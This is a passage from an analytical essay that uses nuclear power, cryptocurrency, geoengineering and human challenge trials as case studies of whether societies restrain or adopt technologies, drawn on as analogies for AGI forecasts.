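Eash-Gates and colleagues used the builders' accounts to look for the causes of the rise in American costs. Across 107 plants, they estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of American capacity. Switching to new designs could not explain the increase, because costs rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities had used most. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

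They then broke down the increase in one design's cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of it. These costs cover what is needed to build a plant but doesn't become part of it, such as engineers, supervisors and temporary buildings. A government cost database listed several related causes, including new safety rules, redesigns to meet them, work that crews had to tear out and redo, and low morale.

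According to interviews from the period, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, got in one another's way or had to wait for other crews. Koomey and Hultman note that many projects also started with as little as 10% of the design finished, which made expensive changes almost certain.

Construction productivity hasn't recovered. When Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina were the only American nuclear projects started since the 1990s. Crews at the two sites placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed. The owners abandoned VC Summer in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

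### Did regulation make reactors ten times as expensive?

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building an American nuclear plant to safety oversight. As evidence, the AI Impacts case study of nuclear power reports that reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. If safety oversight did cause the increase, nuclear power is an example of a government stopping a technology without banning it.

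The mechanism is believable because the NRC kept tightening its rules, and changes made during construction did the most harm. AI Impacts adds that regulators are blamed if they approve a plant that has an accident, but get little credit if they approve one that works well. This gives them a strong reason to ask for one more safeguard.

But regulation was only part of what changed between the 1960s and the late 1970s, so comparing the two periods doesn't isolate its effect. St. Lucie 2, a reactor in Florida, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study by Lovering and colleagues. Other plants built in the same period under the same federal rules cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, the highest figure that *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) takes from the study. Differences in management, location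 and luck must explain much of that gap.

Some delays were the utilities' own choice and had nothing to do with regulators. When demand slowed, some utilities built more slowly because they no longer needed the plants so soon.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety rules on the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. The shell's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to other declines in performance during construction.

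The 30% is probably too low for regulation as a whole. Some of the redesign was meant to improve safety, and changing rules may have contributed to poor morale and wasted time. The shell's direct cost was also only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. As a rough check, though, suppose regulation caused 30% of a ninefold rise. The increase is eight times the original cost, and 30% of that is 2.4 times the original cost, so regulation alone would have raised the cost to about 3.4 times its original level.

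AI Impacts reaches a similar figure for what better regulation could save. It assumes American builders could match South Korean costs, which are a quarter of American ones. Even this fourfold saving is generous, since South Korea differs from the United States in more than its regulations. A factor of two to four is therefore much easier to defend than a factor of ten, and would still be enough to stop many projects.

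It is also debatable what should count as a cost of regulation. Koomey and Hultman argue that some new rules were justified after Three Mile Island, even if regulators sometimes went too far. If the reactors of the 1960s were cheap partly because they were less safe, then part of the later cost increase paid for making reactors acceptably safe. Pielke calls the whole increase a policy choice because other countries avoided a similar one. That seems too strong, since a government can't simply choose to have well-run construction sites.

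### Countries that refused

Some governments rejected nuclear power openly. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, 70–80% of Italian voters took the antinuclear side on each of three referendum questions. Italy had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. In 2023 AI Impacts also listed Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Georgia and Uruguay as countries where nuclear power was illegal.

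In Germany, a local protest against a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement that helped create the Green Party. No reactor project started after 1982, and the Fukushima accident led Angela Merkel's government to close the existing plants. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting about half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

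These closures are the clearest cases of restraint in the history of nuclear power. Germany's reactors were already built, so construction costs can't explain why they closed. Many Germans would dispute the estimate, which depends on how much weight one gives a small chance of a terrible accident, but the government still gave up working reactors that produced cheap electricity.

### Countries that built

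France responded to the oil crisis in the opposite way. Its government announced a huge nuclear program, the Messmer Plan, without a public or parliamentary debate. Large protests had little effect. Builders repeated the same designs and usually finished the standard 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, according to Pielke, while American plants of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200. French costs stayed fairly stable within each design, then rose when the industry moved to a larger, more complicated one.

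South Korea skipped the demonstration stage and began by importing large reactors. One utility designed, built and ran them all. The country aimed to get 60% of its electricity from reactors, but the share still stalled at about 30%, for political reasons, after Fukushima and a scandal over counterfeit parts.

An expert group at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2020) cited the French, Japanese and South Korean programs as evidence that governments can keep costs and risks down. That is probably right, but doing so takes decades of political support. Many of the conditions that helped, such as a single national utility, would be hard to create in the United States.

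### Fewer plants, less learning

AI Impacts argues that restricting the use of a technology also holds back its development. Applied to reactors, the feedback goes like this:

1. Regulation, opposition or weak demand reduces the number of new plants.
2. Builders and suppliers get less practice, and engineers have fewer chances to try out improvements.
3. Costs stop falling, or rise as experienced workers leave and suppliers close.
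4. Utilities order even fewer plants, and the cycle repeats.

Nuclear capacity grew by 29% a year in the decade before 1975 and by about 5.5% a year over the next 25 years. If each doubling of capacity cut costs by 20%, costs would fall by about 8% a year at the faster growth rate and by less than 2% a year at the slower one. A modest setback that slows growth could therefore leave a technology much more expensive than it would otherwise have become.

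But in the simple model, slower building can only make costs fall more slowly, not rise. American costs were already rising around 1970, while the industry was expanding quickly, so the feedback can't have started the increase. It better explains what happened later at Vogtle and VC Summer, where crews had little recent experience and lacked some of the necessary skills.

China's experience also suggests that practice matters less for reactors than for most products. In his talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu reported that Chinese firms got faster at building the structures but slower at installing the equipment, which differs between designs and has become more complicated. The second reactor at a site took about as long as the first. Costs fell mainly because Chinese companies replaced foreign suppliers. The same Chinese design costs about twice as much to build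 in Pakistan as in China.

Nuclear power probably stalled partly because reactors are enormous projects that crews build outdoors, each on a different site. Factories make solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers far more chances to improve.

### Coal and gas as substitutes

Barnett and colleagues explain the restraint by arguing that a technology is easy to restrict when an alternative does the job about as well for about the same price. People without nuclear power could still get electricity from coal, gas, oil or dams.

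The American evidence supports them. Pielke shows that since 2000, gas-fired generation has more than tripled while nuclear generation has stayed flat. A gas plant can be expensive to run but is cheap to build, so its owner risks less money before selling any electricity. AI Impacts cites a 2020 estimate that the full cost of electricity from a new American plant is $129–198 per megawatt-hour for nuclear and $44–73 for gas.

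France also fits the argument. It had little oil of its own, so its alternatives to nuclear power were worse, and it built reactors. Italy fits less well, because it also relied on imported fuel but gave up nuclear power.

Policy also affects how good a substitute is. Coal and gas looked better partly because regulation had made reactors more expensive. Coal was also a much better substitute for utilities than for the public. By one estimate that AI Impacts uses, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power kills 0.03. Utilities didn't pay for those deaths, so they had no financial reason to avoid them. Countries that burned coal instead of building reactors gave up a large benefit, most of which no company could have collected.

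### Nuclear weapons as the harder test

Barnett and colleagues say that the true test of whether people can control technology is one that has no substitute, and they propose nuclear weapons as an example. Nuclear weapons are vastly more powerful than conventional bombs, and many countries developed and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The number has grown slowly since 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature and five countries had tested a nuclear weapon. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. In his essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger points out that far more countries could have built nuclear weapons. By his count, only the United States and France developed them independently.

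Heninger also credits test bans with helping to limit the power of nuclear weapons, since the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because more accurate missiles reduced the need for enormous bombs and the military might have lost interest in them anyway.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that many countries without nuclear weapons had a substitute, an ally who had them. Germany and Japan could probably build their own but rely on American ones. This is a reasonable explanation of why they held back, but it also means that nuclear weapons are no longer a clean test of a technology with no substitute. If an alliance can substitute for the most powerful weapon ever made, almost any technology might have a substitute.

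The nuclear bomb is better evidence that somebody will build a decisive technology than that everybody will. The treaties came after the first bomb and have mainly limited how many countries own one. The fact that there are only nine nuclear powers is therefore quite encouraging for people who want to limit how many governments or companies control AGI, but much less so for those who want to stop it from ever existing.

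### Cost, demand or decision

If cost stopped nuclear power, its history shows that high costs can limit how widely a technology spreads even when they don't prevent people from building it. They didn't prevent the first reactors, and they don't stop determined governments from building reactors today. A technology that stalls because of cost can also recover if somebody finds a cheaper way to make it. Similarly, somebody could build AGI that remains too expensive to replace most workers for a long time.

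Low demand is an even weaker barrier, because demand can recover without any improvement in the technology. Data centers are now reviving demand for nuclear power. The forecasters mistakenly assumed that demand would keep growing at its old rate. A forecast that AGI will transform the economy by a certain year could fail in the same way if businesses are slow to find uses for it.

Only deliberate decisions show that people can refuse a technology that works and that they can afford. Such decisions mattered a great deal in Italy and Germany. Regulation also mattered in the United States, but it added to problems with demand and construction that would have hurt the industry anyway. Each refusal applied to only one country, and China could keep building reactors after Germany closed its own. This didn't defeat the purpose of Germany's decision, because Germans mainly wanted to be rid of nearby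 reactors. But a country that gave up AGI because it feared a machine nobody could control would still be in danger if another country built one.

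## Cryptocurrency: the prediction that it would replace banks

Building a reactor takes a utility, a regulator's permission and billions of dollars. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, needed only one person or a small group to write the software and some volunteers to run it. Most governments let it spread. Its history therefore shows what can happen to a confident forecast when a technology faces few obstacles.

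### What Bitcoin was meant to do

In October 2008 somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity is still unknown, sent a short paper, *Bitcoin*, to a mailing list for cryptographers. The paper proposed electronic cash that one person could send directly to another "without going through a financial institution".

The main obstacle was double-spending. A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and pay two people with the same coin. Banks prevent this by keeping the official record of who has how much. Nakamoto wanted a reliable record without a bank to keep it.

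The solution was a shared ledger, now called a blockchain. A payer broadcasts a message with a digital signature, which only she can produce but anyone can check. Computers on the network race to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. About every ten minutes, one of them wins, adds a block of the latest payments to the ledger, and receives new bitcoins as a reward. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it. Anyone who altered an old payment would change its block's fingerprint, and would have to solve the puzzles again for that block and every later one. When two versions of the ledger exist, the computers accept the longer chain.

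Announcing the design, Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, explained that honest participants will produce the longest chain as long as they control most of the computing power. Suppose an attacker controls a share *q* of that power, less than half, and is *z* blocks behind. The chance that he ever catches up is

(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*.

An attacker who has 10% of the computing power and is six blocks behind has a (1/9)⁶ chance of ever catching up, or about 1 in 530,000. An attacker with more than half of the computing power would eventually catch up.

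Bitcoin's design works, and its network has run since January 2009. Thieves have stolen huge sums from exchanges and careless owners, but there is no evidence that anyone has broken Bitcoin's cryptography, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Hits Two-Year Low* (2026).

### A single world currency

Jack Dorsey, who ran both Twitter and the payments company Square, told The Times of London in March 2018 that the world would ultimately have a single currency and that he believed it would be Bitcoin. He thought this would happen "probably over ten years, but it could go faster" (Shen, 2018, *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Says Bitcoin Will Be the World’s Universal Currency*). If "over ten years" meant within ten years, his deadline is March 2028, but if it meant more than ten years, he didn't set one.

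Dorsey stood to gain if people believed him, since Square's app let customers buy and sell bitcoin. Others in finance disagreed at the time, including Steve Strongin, the head of research at Goldman Sachs, who expected new cryptocurrencies to emerge.

It is too early to call Dorsey's prediction wrong, but there is little sign of it coming true. Bitcoin's price has still risen roughly fivefold, from about $9,000 when he spoke to $46,506 on December 6, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026). Someone who bought bitcoin because of his forecast would have profited even though almost nobody uses it as he expected, so a rising price is poor evidence that a technology is doing what its promoters said it would do.

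### A tenth of the world's GDP

In March 2015, the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would arrive, and received 816 responses. *Deep Shift* (2015), its report on the survey, found that 58% of respondents expected 10% of world GDP to be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2025, while 20% said this would never happen. It also found that 73% expected a government to have collected tax through a blockchain by 2025.

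The GDP forecast has a conceptual problem, because nobody can literally store a tenth of GDP on a blockchain. GDP is a *flow*, the value of everything produced in a year, but what people store is a *stock*, the amount that exists at one moment. If a woman earns $80,000 a year and has $8,000 in the bank, her savings equal 10% of her income, but we can't tell from this how much of this year's income she saved.

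One can still compare the two numbers, as the World Economic Forum did. World GDP in 2025 was about $117 trillion, so the forecast required blockchains to hold about $11.7 trillion. All cryptocurrencies together were worth roughly $4.3 trillion at their peak in October 2025, or 3.7% of GDP, and about $3 trillion at the end of the year, or 2.6%. The forecast was about four times the year-end value. Even the October peak was less than 1% of the world's total household wealth, which is also a stock.

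The panel's forecast was off by a factor of four, a smaller miss than the tenfold error in the nuclear forecasts, and the panel deserves some credit for that. The World Economic Forum put the value of all bitcoin in 2015 at around $20 billion, or 0.025% of world GDP. That was probably much too high, since about 14 million bitcoins at around $250 each come to $3.5 billion. Most people in 2015 would have dismissed a forecast of growth from there to $3 trillion. But this was growth in what investors would pay for the coins, which may have little to do with how much anyone used them.

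If "stored" meant something like "paid", the result would depend on which payments counted. *Stablecoins* are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Reap, a company that sells stablecoin services, cites estimates that $28–62 trillion moved in stablecoins in 2025 (Reap 2026). That total, 24–53% of world GDP, would seem to beat the forecast easily, but only $350–550 billion of it, or 0.3–0.5% of GDP, was payments in the real economy. The rest was trading and people moving funds between wallets and exchanges.

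The tax forecast came true early, but in a trivial way. Starting in November 2018, Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin through a company that converted the coins to dollars. Fewer than ten businesses paid this way, and the state suspended the program within a year. El Salvador began accepting bitcoin for national taxes in 2021 and has since stopped.

### The same panel on AI

Two of the respondents' other predictions were about AI in boardrooms and audits, and a third was about driverless cars, which depend on AI. The table lists all three beside the two blockchain forecasts.

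| Prediction | Expected it by 2025 | Said "never" | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government collects tax through a blockchain | 73% | 12% | Happened, on a tiny scale |
| Blockchains store 10% of world GDP | 58% | 20% | About 2.6% |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | 5% | Did not happen |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | 1% | About 0.001% |
| An AI machine sits on a corporate board | 45% | 31% | Arguably happened |

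The driverless-car forecast did far worse than the blockchain one. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025, in a country with more than 280 million vehicles. Respondents had been more confident about driverless cars than about almost any blockchain forecast, with only 1% saying they would never reach 10% of cars.

Auditors were using AI tools by 2025, but accountants still ran the audits and signed the opinions. The forecast might have come true if "performed by AI" meant only that someone on the audit team used an AI tool.

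The board prediction is harder to judge. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014, before the survey, that an algorithm had joined its board. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund said it had given an AI system a vote on its board. Many countries require company directors to be human, so these appointments were partly for publicity. Still, of the three predictions, the one about AI is the only one that has arguably come true, though respondents doubted it most.

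The two forecasts that came true, or arguably did, needed only one example anywhere in the world, while the three that failed needed a large share of something, such as cars or audits. One enthusiastic official can arrange a first example, but replacing 10% of a country's cars means persuading millions of people and building the new cars.

The technology executives in the survey were too optimistic about the spread of both cryptocurrency and AI, so the survey doesn't show that they were wrong about cryptocurrency and right about AI. They also had no chance to predict what AI would be best at ten years later, because none of the 21 tipping points was about machines that could hold a conversation, write software or prove theorems.

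### How Americans use it

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), surveyed American households in October 2025. In the Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), 10% of adults had used or held cryptocurrency during the previous year:

| US adults who | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or held it as an investment | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| Paid for something with it | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Sent it to family or friends | 1% | 1% | 1% |
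| Used it in any way | 12% | 7% | 10% |

Meanwhile, 94% of adults had a bank account, either their own or a spouse's, the same share as in 2021. The cryptocurrency figures may be a little high, because people answered the survey online and may be keener on technology than average. Another survey, which the Federal Reserve cites, asked how people had paid for things over the past month. Cash was the most common method, at 83%, and cryptocurrency was the least common, at 0.3%.

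These surveys mostly measure recent use, so the share of Americans who have ever paid with cryptocurrency is probably higher than Belmont's 3% ceiling. But cryptocurrency is not replacing banks for people who paid with it once and then stopped.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that the share of American adults who pay with cryptocurrency fell from nearly 3% in 2021 to under 2% in 2024, or from 6.7 million people to 5.1 million. Among the groups they examined, use grew only among people with poor credit scores, by just 0.3 percentage points.

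People's reasons for paying with cryptocurrency also changed. In 2022, speed, privacy and the recipient's preference were each the main reason for about 20% of them. By 2024, more than 35% cited the recipient's preference, while speed had fallen to 18% and privacy to 12%. The economists infer that use had become more passive. The Federal Reserve's 2025 figures weaken that conclusion somewhat, because the share citing the recipient's preference fell back to 26%. Distrust of banks was a large part of Bitcoin's original appeal, but only 7% in the same survey gave it as their main reason for using cryptocurrency.

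People without bank accounts should benefit most from a way to pay that doesn't require one. They were more likely than people with accounts to use cryptocurrency for transactions (6% compared with 2%), but many more of them, 28%, used money orders or check-cashing shops.

### El Salvador's experiment

The United States is a hard market for a new kind of money because most people already have a bank account and a stable currency. El Salvador looked more promising because most adults had no bank account, and many families depended on money from relatives in the United States, who often paid high fees to send it.

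In September 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar, which it had used since 2001. The law required businesses to accept bitcoin. The government also launched Chivo, a phone app for paying in bitcoin or dollars without fees, and gave $30 in bitcoin to every citizen who signed up.

Many people downloaded Chivo to get the $30 bonus. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households in early 2022 and found that most people who had downloaded it stopped using it once they had spent the bonus. Those who kept paying with bitcoin tended to be young, educated men who already had bank accounts, the opposite of what the government had hoped for. It didn't help that bitcoin's price fell from around $50,000 when the law took effect to under $17,000 at the end of 2022.

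In December 2024 El Salvador's government agreed to scale back its bitcoin policy in return for a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund. The next month the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary for businesses and stopped people from paying taxes with it. Most Salvadorans had given up on bitcoin nearly three years earlier, so supporters of the policy may be right to blame foreign lenders for the change in the law, but not for the public's loss of interest.

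A better launch might have won more users. Chivo often failed in its first weeks, and thieves used other people's identities to claim the bonus. El Salvador already used the dollar, so bitcoin offered its people no escape from inflation. A country with a collapsing currency would be a fairer test, but people in such countries mostly seem to want dollars, and those who use cryptocurrency often choose stablecoins.

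### Why it didn't replace banks

Bitcoin's most obvious problem is its unstable value. On December 2, 2026, one bitcoin cost $59,629, according to Investing News Network's *Today's Crypto News* (2026). Business Today's *Crypto fear hits record extreme after Bitcoin crashes below $42,000* (2026) reported a price below $42,000 three days later. The day after that, the price rose by almost 12%. A shop that accepted bitcoin on December 2 and kept it would have lost about 30% by the weekend, far more than most shops earn on a sale. Central banks can create more money when people want to hold more of it, but Bitcoin's software will never issue more than 21 million coins, so changes in demand directly affect the price.

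Bitcoin is also slow. A block holds a few thousand payments, so Bitcoin can process about seven a second, or 220 million a year. If everyone on earth used it, each person could make one payment about every 36 years. Bigger blocks would allow more payments but make the ledger harder to store and check, so fewer people could keep their own copy. Newer blockchains handle thousands of payments a second, usually by relying on fewer or more powerful computers. Most people don't pay with those either, so speed can't be the main reason cryptocurrency hasn't replaced banks.

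Network effects probably matter more. A currency is useful mainly because other people accept it. If 2% of the people a customer deals with take cryptocurrency, she still needs dollars for the other 98%, even if cryptocurrency is slightly better wherever she can use it. And once she has a bank account for her dollars, she has little reason to use cryptocurrency as well. The surveys fit this explanation, since the most common reason for paying with cryptocurrency was that the recipient wanted it. The same effect could speed up adoption if enough people switched, but El Salvador's government tried to get everyone to switch at once and still failed.

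Banks also protect their customers. The US government insures deposits up to $250,000 at each bank, while someone who loses the key to her bitcoins loses the money. The Federal Reserve found that 65% of people who experienced fraud involving cryptocurrency lost money they never got back, compared with 31% for debit cards. The median victim who lost money through a debit card eventually recovered all of it. With cryptocurrency, the median loss was $1,200 at first and $900 after any recovery.

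Nakamoto's design also left out most of what a bank does. When a bank grants a mortgage, it creates a new deposit in the borrower's account, then spends years collecting repayments and bearing the risk of default. A payment ledger provides no way to judge whether someone will repay, so cryptocurrency lenders usually demand collateral worth more than the loan. World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, recently owed about $7.4 million against collateral of roughly $9 million, according to Investing News Network. Such a loan can be useful to a trader, but it doesn't help a couple who need to borrow because they don't have the money to buy their first home.

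Having nobody in charge also makes Bitcoin hard to repair. Someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out some owners' private keys and take their coins. IBTimes UK reports an estimate that about 6 million bitcoins, 30% of those issued, could eventually be exposed. A bank could order its engineers to replace the vulnerable software, but Bitcoin's developers, exchanges and owners have to agree on a change, and in December 2026 the proposed fixes were still drafts.

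Law partly explains why cryptocurrency did not become everyday money. American tax rules treat a purchase with bitcoin as a sale of the coins, so someone who buys a sandwich with bitcoin may have to report a capital gain. China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021. But Americans were free to pay with cryptocurrency, and Salvadorans got a bonus for trying it. In those two countries, it failed as everyday money mainly because people preferred what they already had. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate restraint than Germany's decision to close its reactors.

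### Stablecoins and the banks' own tokens

A defender of cryptocurrency can answer that it succeeded in another way, as an asset that a great many people choose to hold. All cryptocurrencies together were worth $1.71 trillion on December 6, 2026, even after a crash. Two days earlier, The Business Times' *Crypto market value sinks below US$2 trillion on AI, quantum panic* (2026) reported that the total had fallen below $2 trillion for the first time in two years and that bitcoin had lost more than half its value since October 2025. Many people own cryptocurrency through funds traded on the stock exchange, from which investors withdrew a record $6.2 billion in November. These owners rely on financial institutions to hold it for them, although Nakamoto invented bitcoin to avoid such institutions.

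Stablecoins are a more serious challenge to banks because they solve the problem of unstable value. A company issues a coin for each dollar it receives and promises to buy it back for a dollar. All stablecoins together were worth $310 billion in December 2025, according to CoinDesk Data's *Stablecoins & CBDCs Report* (2026). Reap gives $308 billion for August 2026, up 14% from a year earlier but below a peak in May. That is less than 2% of the roughly $18 trillion Americans keep in bank deposits, and foreigners hold many of the coins.

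Almost all stablecoins are in dollars. Those in other national currencies were worth only about $1.2 billion in total in February 2026, according to a report by Dune (2026) with the card company Visa. Dorsey expected one currency to take over on the internet. The dollar has done so among stablecoins, but the American government issues it.

The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (July 2025) gave stablecoins a legal framework. It requires issuers to hold at least one dollar in reserve for every dollar of stablecoins. The reserves can include cash, bank deposits and Treasury bonds that mature within 93 days. Issuers also have to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy coins. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), a summary for lawmakers, adds that issuers can't pay interest to holders and that the government doesn't insure the coins. The law doesn't stop exchanges from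 paying interest to their customers, and banks fear this could draw deposits away.

This makes stablecoins fairly safe but also dependent on the institutions that Bitcoin was supposed to bypass. A holder has to trust a company, which keeps its reserves in banks and government debt and answers to a regulator. Holders can still briefly lose that trust, as in late November 2026, when a stablecoin called USD1 lost six cents of its one-dollar value over a weekend.

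Stablecoins also can't easily take over lending. If a customer moves $1,000 from her bank into a stablecoin, the issuer may buy Treasury bills with it. Her money then finances the government instead of a mortgage or a small business. If the issuer deposits the money in a bank, it returns to the banking system.

The GENIUS Act also lets banks' subsidiaries issue stablecoins, and it permits banks to issue *tokenized deposits*, which are ordinary deposits recorded on a blockchain. Activant Capital (2026), an investment firm with a stake in the industry, lists JPMorgan Chase, Visa, Mastercard and the international payment network SWIFT among the established companies with stablecoin projects. If these projects succeed, blockchains may carry a large share of the world's payments while customers keep the same banks and cards.

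The law hasn't had its full effect yet, so it is too early to say that stablecoins will never take much business from banks. Their main federal regulator issued its final rules in October 2026, and they take effect on January 18, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). Most of the other agencies' rules are still proposals. Stablecoins could grow quickly once large companies know what is legal, especially for payments between countries, where banks are often slow and expensive.

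### Built, but not displacing

Cryptocurrency completed the first of the three stages, got partway through the second and failed at the third, which was to replace banks. Banks have kept their customers, and some banks are now adopting the technology.

Bitcoin's failure to replace banks is a useful warning to anyone who expects AGI to replace most workers soon after it is invented. If AGI turned out to be only slightly better than existing staff, or better at only part of the job, employers might keep their staff for the same reason that shoppers kept their debit cards. This isn't evidence that AGI will never be built, because Bitcoin itself was built.

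## Technologies that were deliberately held back

Cryptocurrency disappointed its promoters without anyone having to stop it. Cases in which people chose to forgo a technology they had strong reasons to want would be a harder test for the view that AGI is inevitable. Several researchers have looked for such cases and found many, although it is often unclear how tempting the technology was, or to whom.

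### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, the research group behind the case study of nuclear power, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. It excludes cases where a company drops a product because it might lose money. The project is about whether ethics, or concern for other people, can outweigh self-interest.

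The researchers found candidate technologies by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger completed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists more than ten candidates that the group had not investigated, including genetically modified crops, airships, fracking and nuclear explosions for construction.

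### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means changing the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. In the most discussed method, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. This could start to lower the average global temperature within months, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026).

AI Impacts estimates that spraying would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Spraying might also reduce solar power and crop growth, which could cost up to about $100 billion a year. Even with the least favorable of these figures, the benefits would be about nine times the costs.

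No country has tried geoengineering. Heninger thinks opponents succeeded by working at three levels, each of which has to come before the next: publication, outdoor experiments and deployment. Before 2006, an informal taboo limited scientists to one or two papers on the idea a year. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist with a Nobel Prize, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Campaigners opposed outdoor experiments, and governments rarely funded them. Governments also seem unwilling to consider deployment without experiments. One argument against the experiments was that nobody had shown geoengineering to be safe, but that was hard to show without experiments.

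But the trillions of dollars would be spread across the whole world. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might want to fund geoengineering to save its market, but the largest ones earn $10–25 billion a year, so it could take much of their profit. It might also turn customers against them.

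The estimate of the benefits also assumes that the side effects would be small. Lazard notes that climate models differ on whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall. A government that feared for its monsoon could refuse geoengineering out of self-interest. Most of the benefits are also decades away, so nobody has given up much yet by waiting. The long shortage of research is better evidence of restraint, because small experiments are cheap and could have helped governments find out whether the benefits were real.

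That restraint is now weakening. In *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, written for a group that campaigns against the technology, Chalmin (2026) calculates that funding for research on reflecting sunlight almost tripled in 2025. A British government agency committed £57 million, and Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, raised $60 million for outdoor trials. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that more than 250 people attended a summit on the subject in October 2026. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding for the field.

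Another startup, Make Sunsets, already releases sulfur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban after the company's first flights there, so the company moved to the United States. By November 2025 it claimed to have launched more than 200 balloons. If each carried 1.7 kilograms, the load Chalmin gives, they would have carried about a third of a tonne in total. The 1991 eruption of the volcano Pinatubo released at least 15 million tonnes and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius.

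Geoengineering the planet is much harder than defying the norm against it, which is easy. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. The decision therefore probably rests with large governments. They have held back for the roughly 50 years since scientists proposed the idea, but they may only have delayed it.

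### Human challenge trials

To test a vaccine, researchers normally give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to it, which takes about two months and needs far fewer people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the organization 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part. Researchers ran a Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials.

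AI Impacts (2023) estimated what the delay cost:

1. The main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began in July 2020 and took four months. Challenge trials would have taken two, so they would have saved two months.
2. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million lives over 25 months.
3. Two months is 8% of that period. Ending the pandemic two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 90,000–110,000 American lives.
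4. For the whole world, one can multiply the money by four and the deaths by six, which gives roughly $3–7 trillion and 500,000–700,000 lives.

These figures are probably too high. AI Impacts also compared American deaths in the years before and after vaccines became available, and on that basis a two-month speedup would have saved only about 20,000 lives. According to the group, a challenge trial also takes at least eight months to prepare, and usually 12 to 18. To be ready by July 2020, researchers would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Heninger also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers to people who were already sick, which might have saved six months, but he calls this very speculative.

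Drug companies had a reason to want faster trials, but they couldn't approve the trials themselves. In the United States, that power belongs to institutional review boards, committees that judge whether research on people is ethical. Congress created the system in 1974 after a series of scandals. In one, doctors at the Willowbrook School in New York had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. Like nuclear regulators, board members have much more to lose from approving a proposal than from rejecting it. Researchers can't appeal the boards' decisions.

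Human challenge trials were only delayed. Researchers carried out at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, and they still use the method. *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine* (Lindert, Mann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a new kind of flu vaccine done this way. Still, at a time when politicians were desperate for a vaccine, ethics committees held back trials that might have saved many thousands of lives.

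### Norms, scientists and the missing beneficiary

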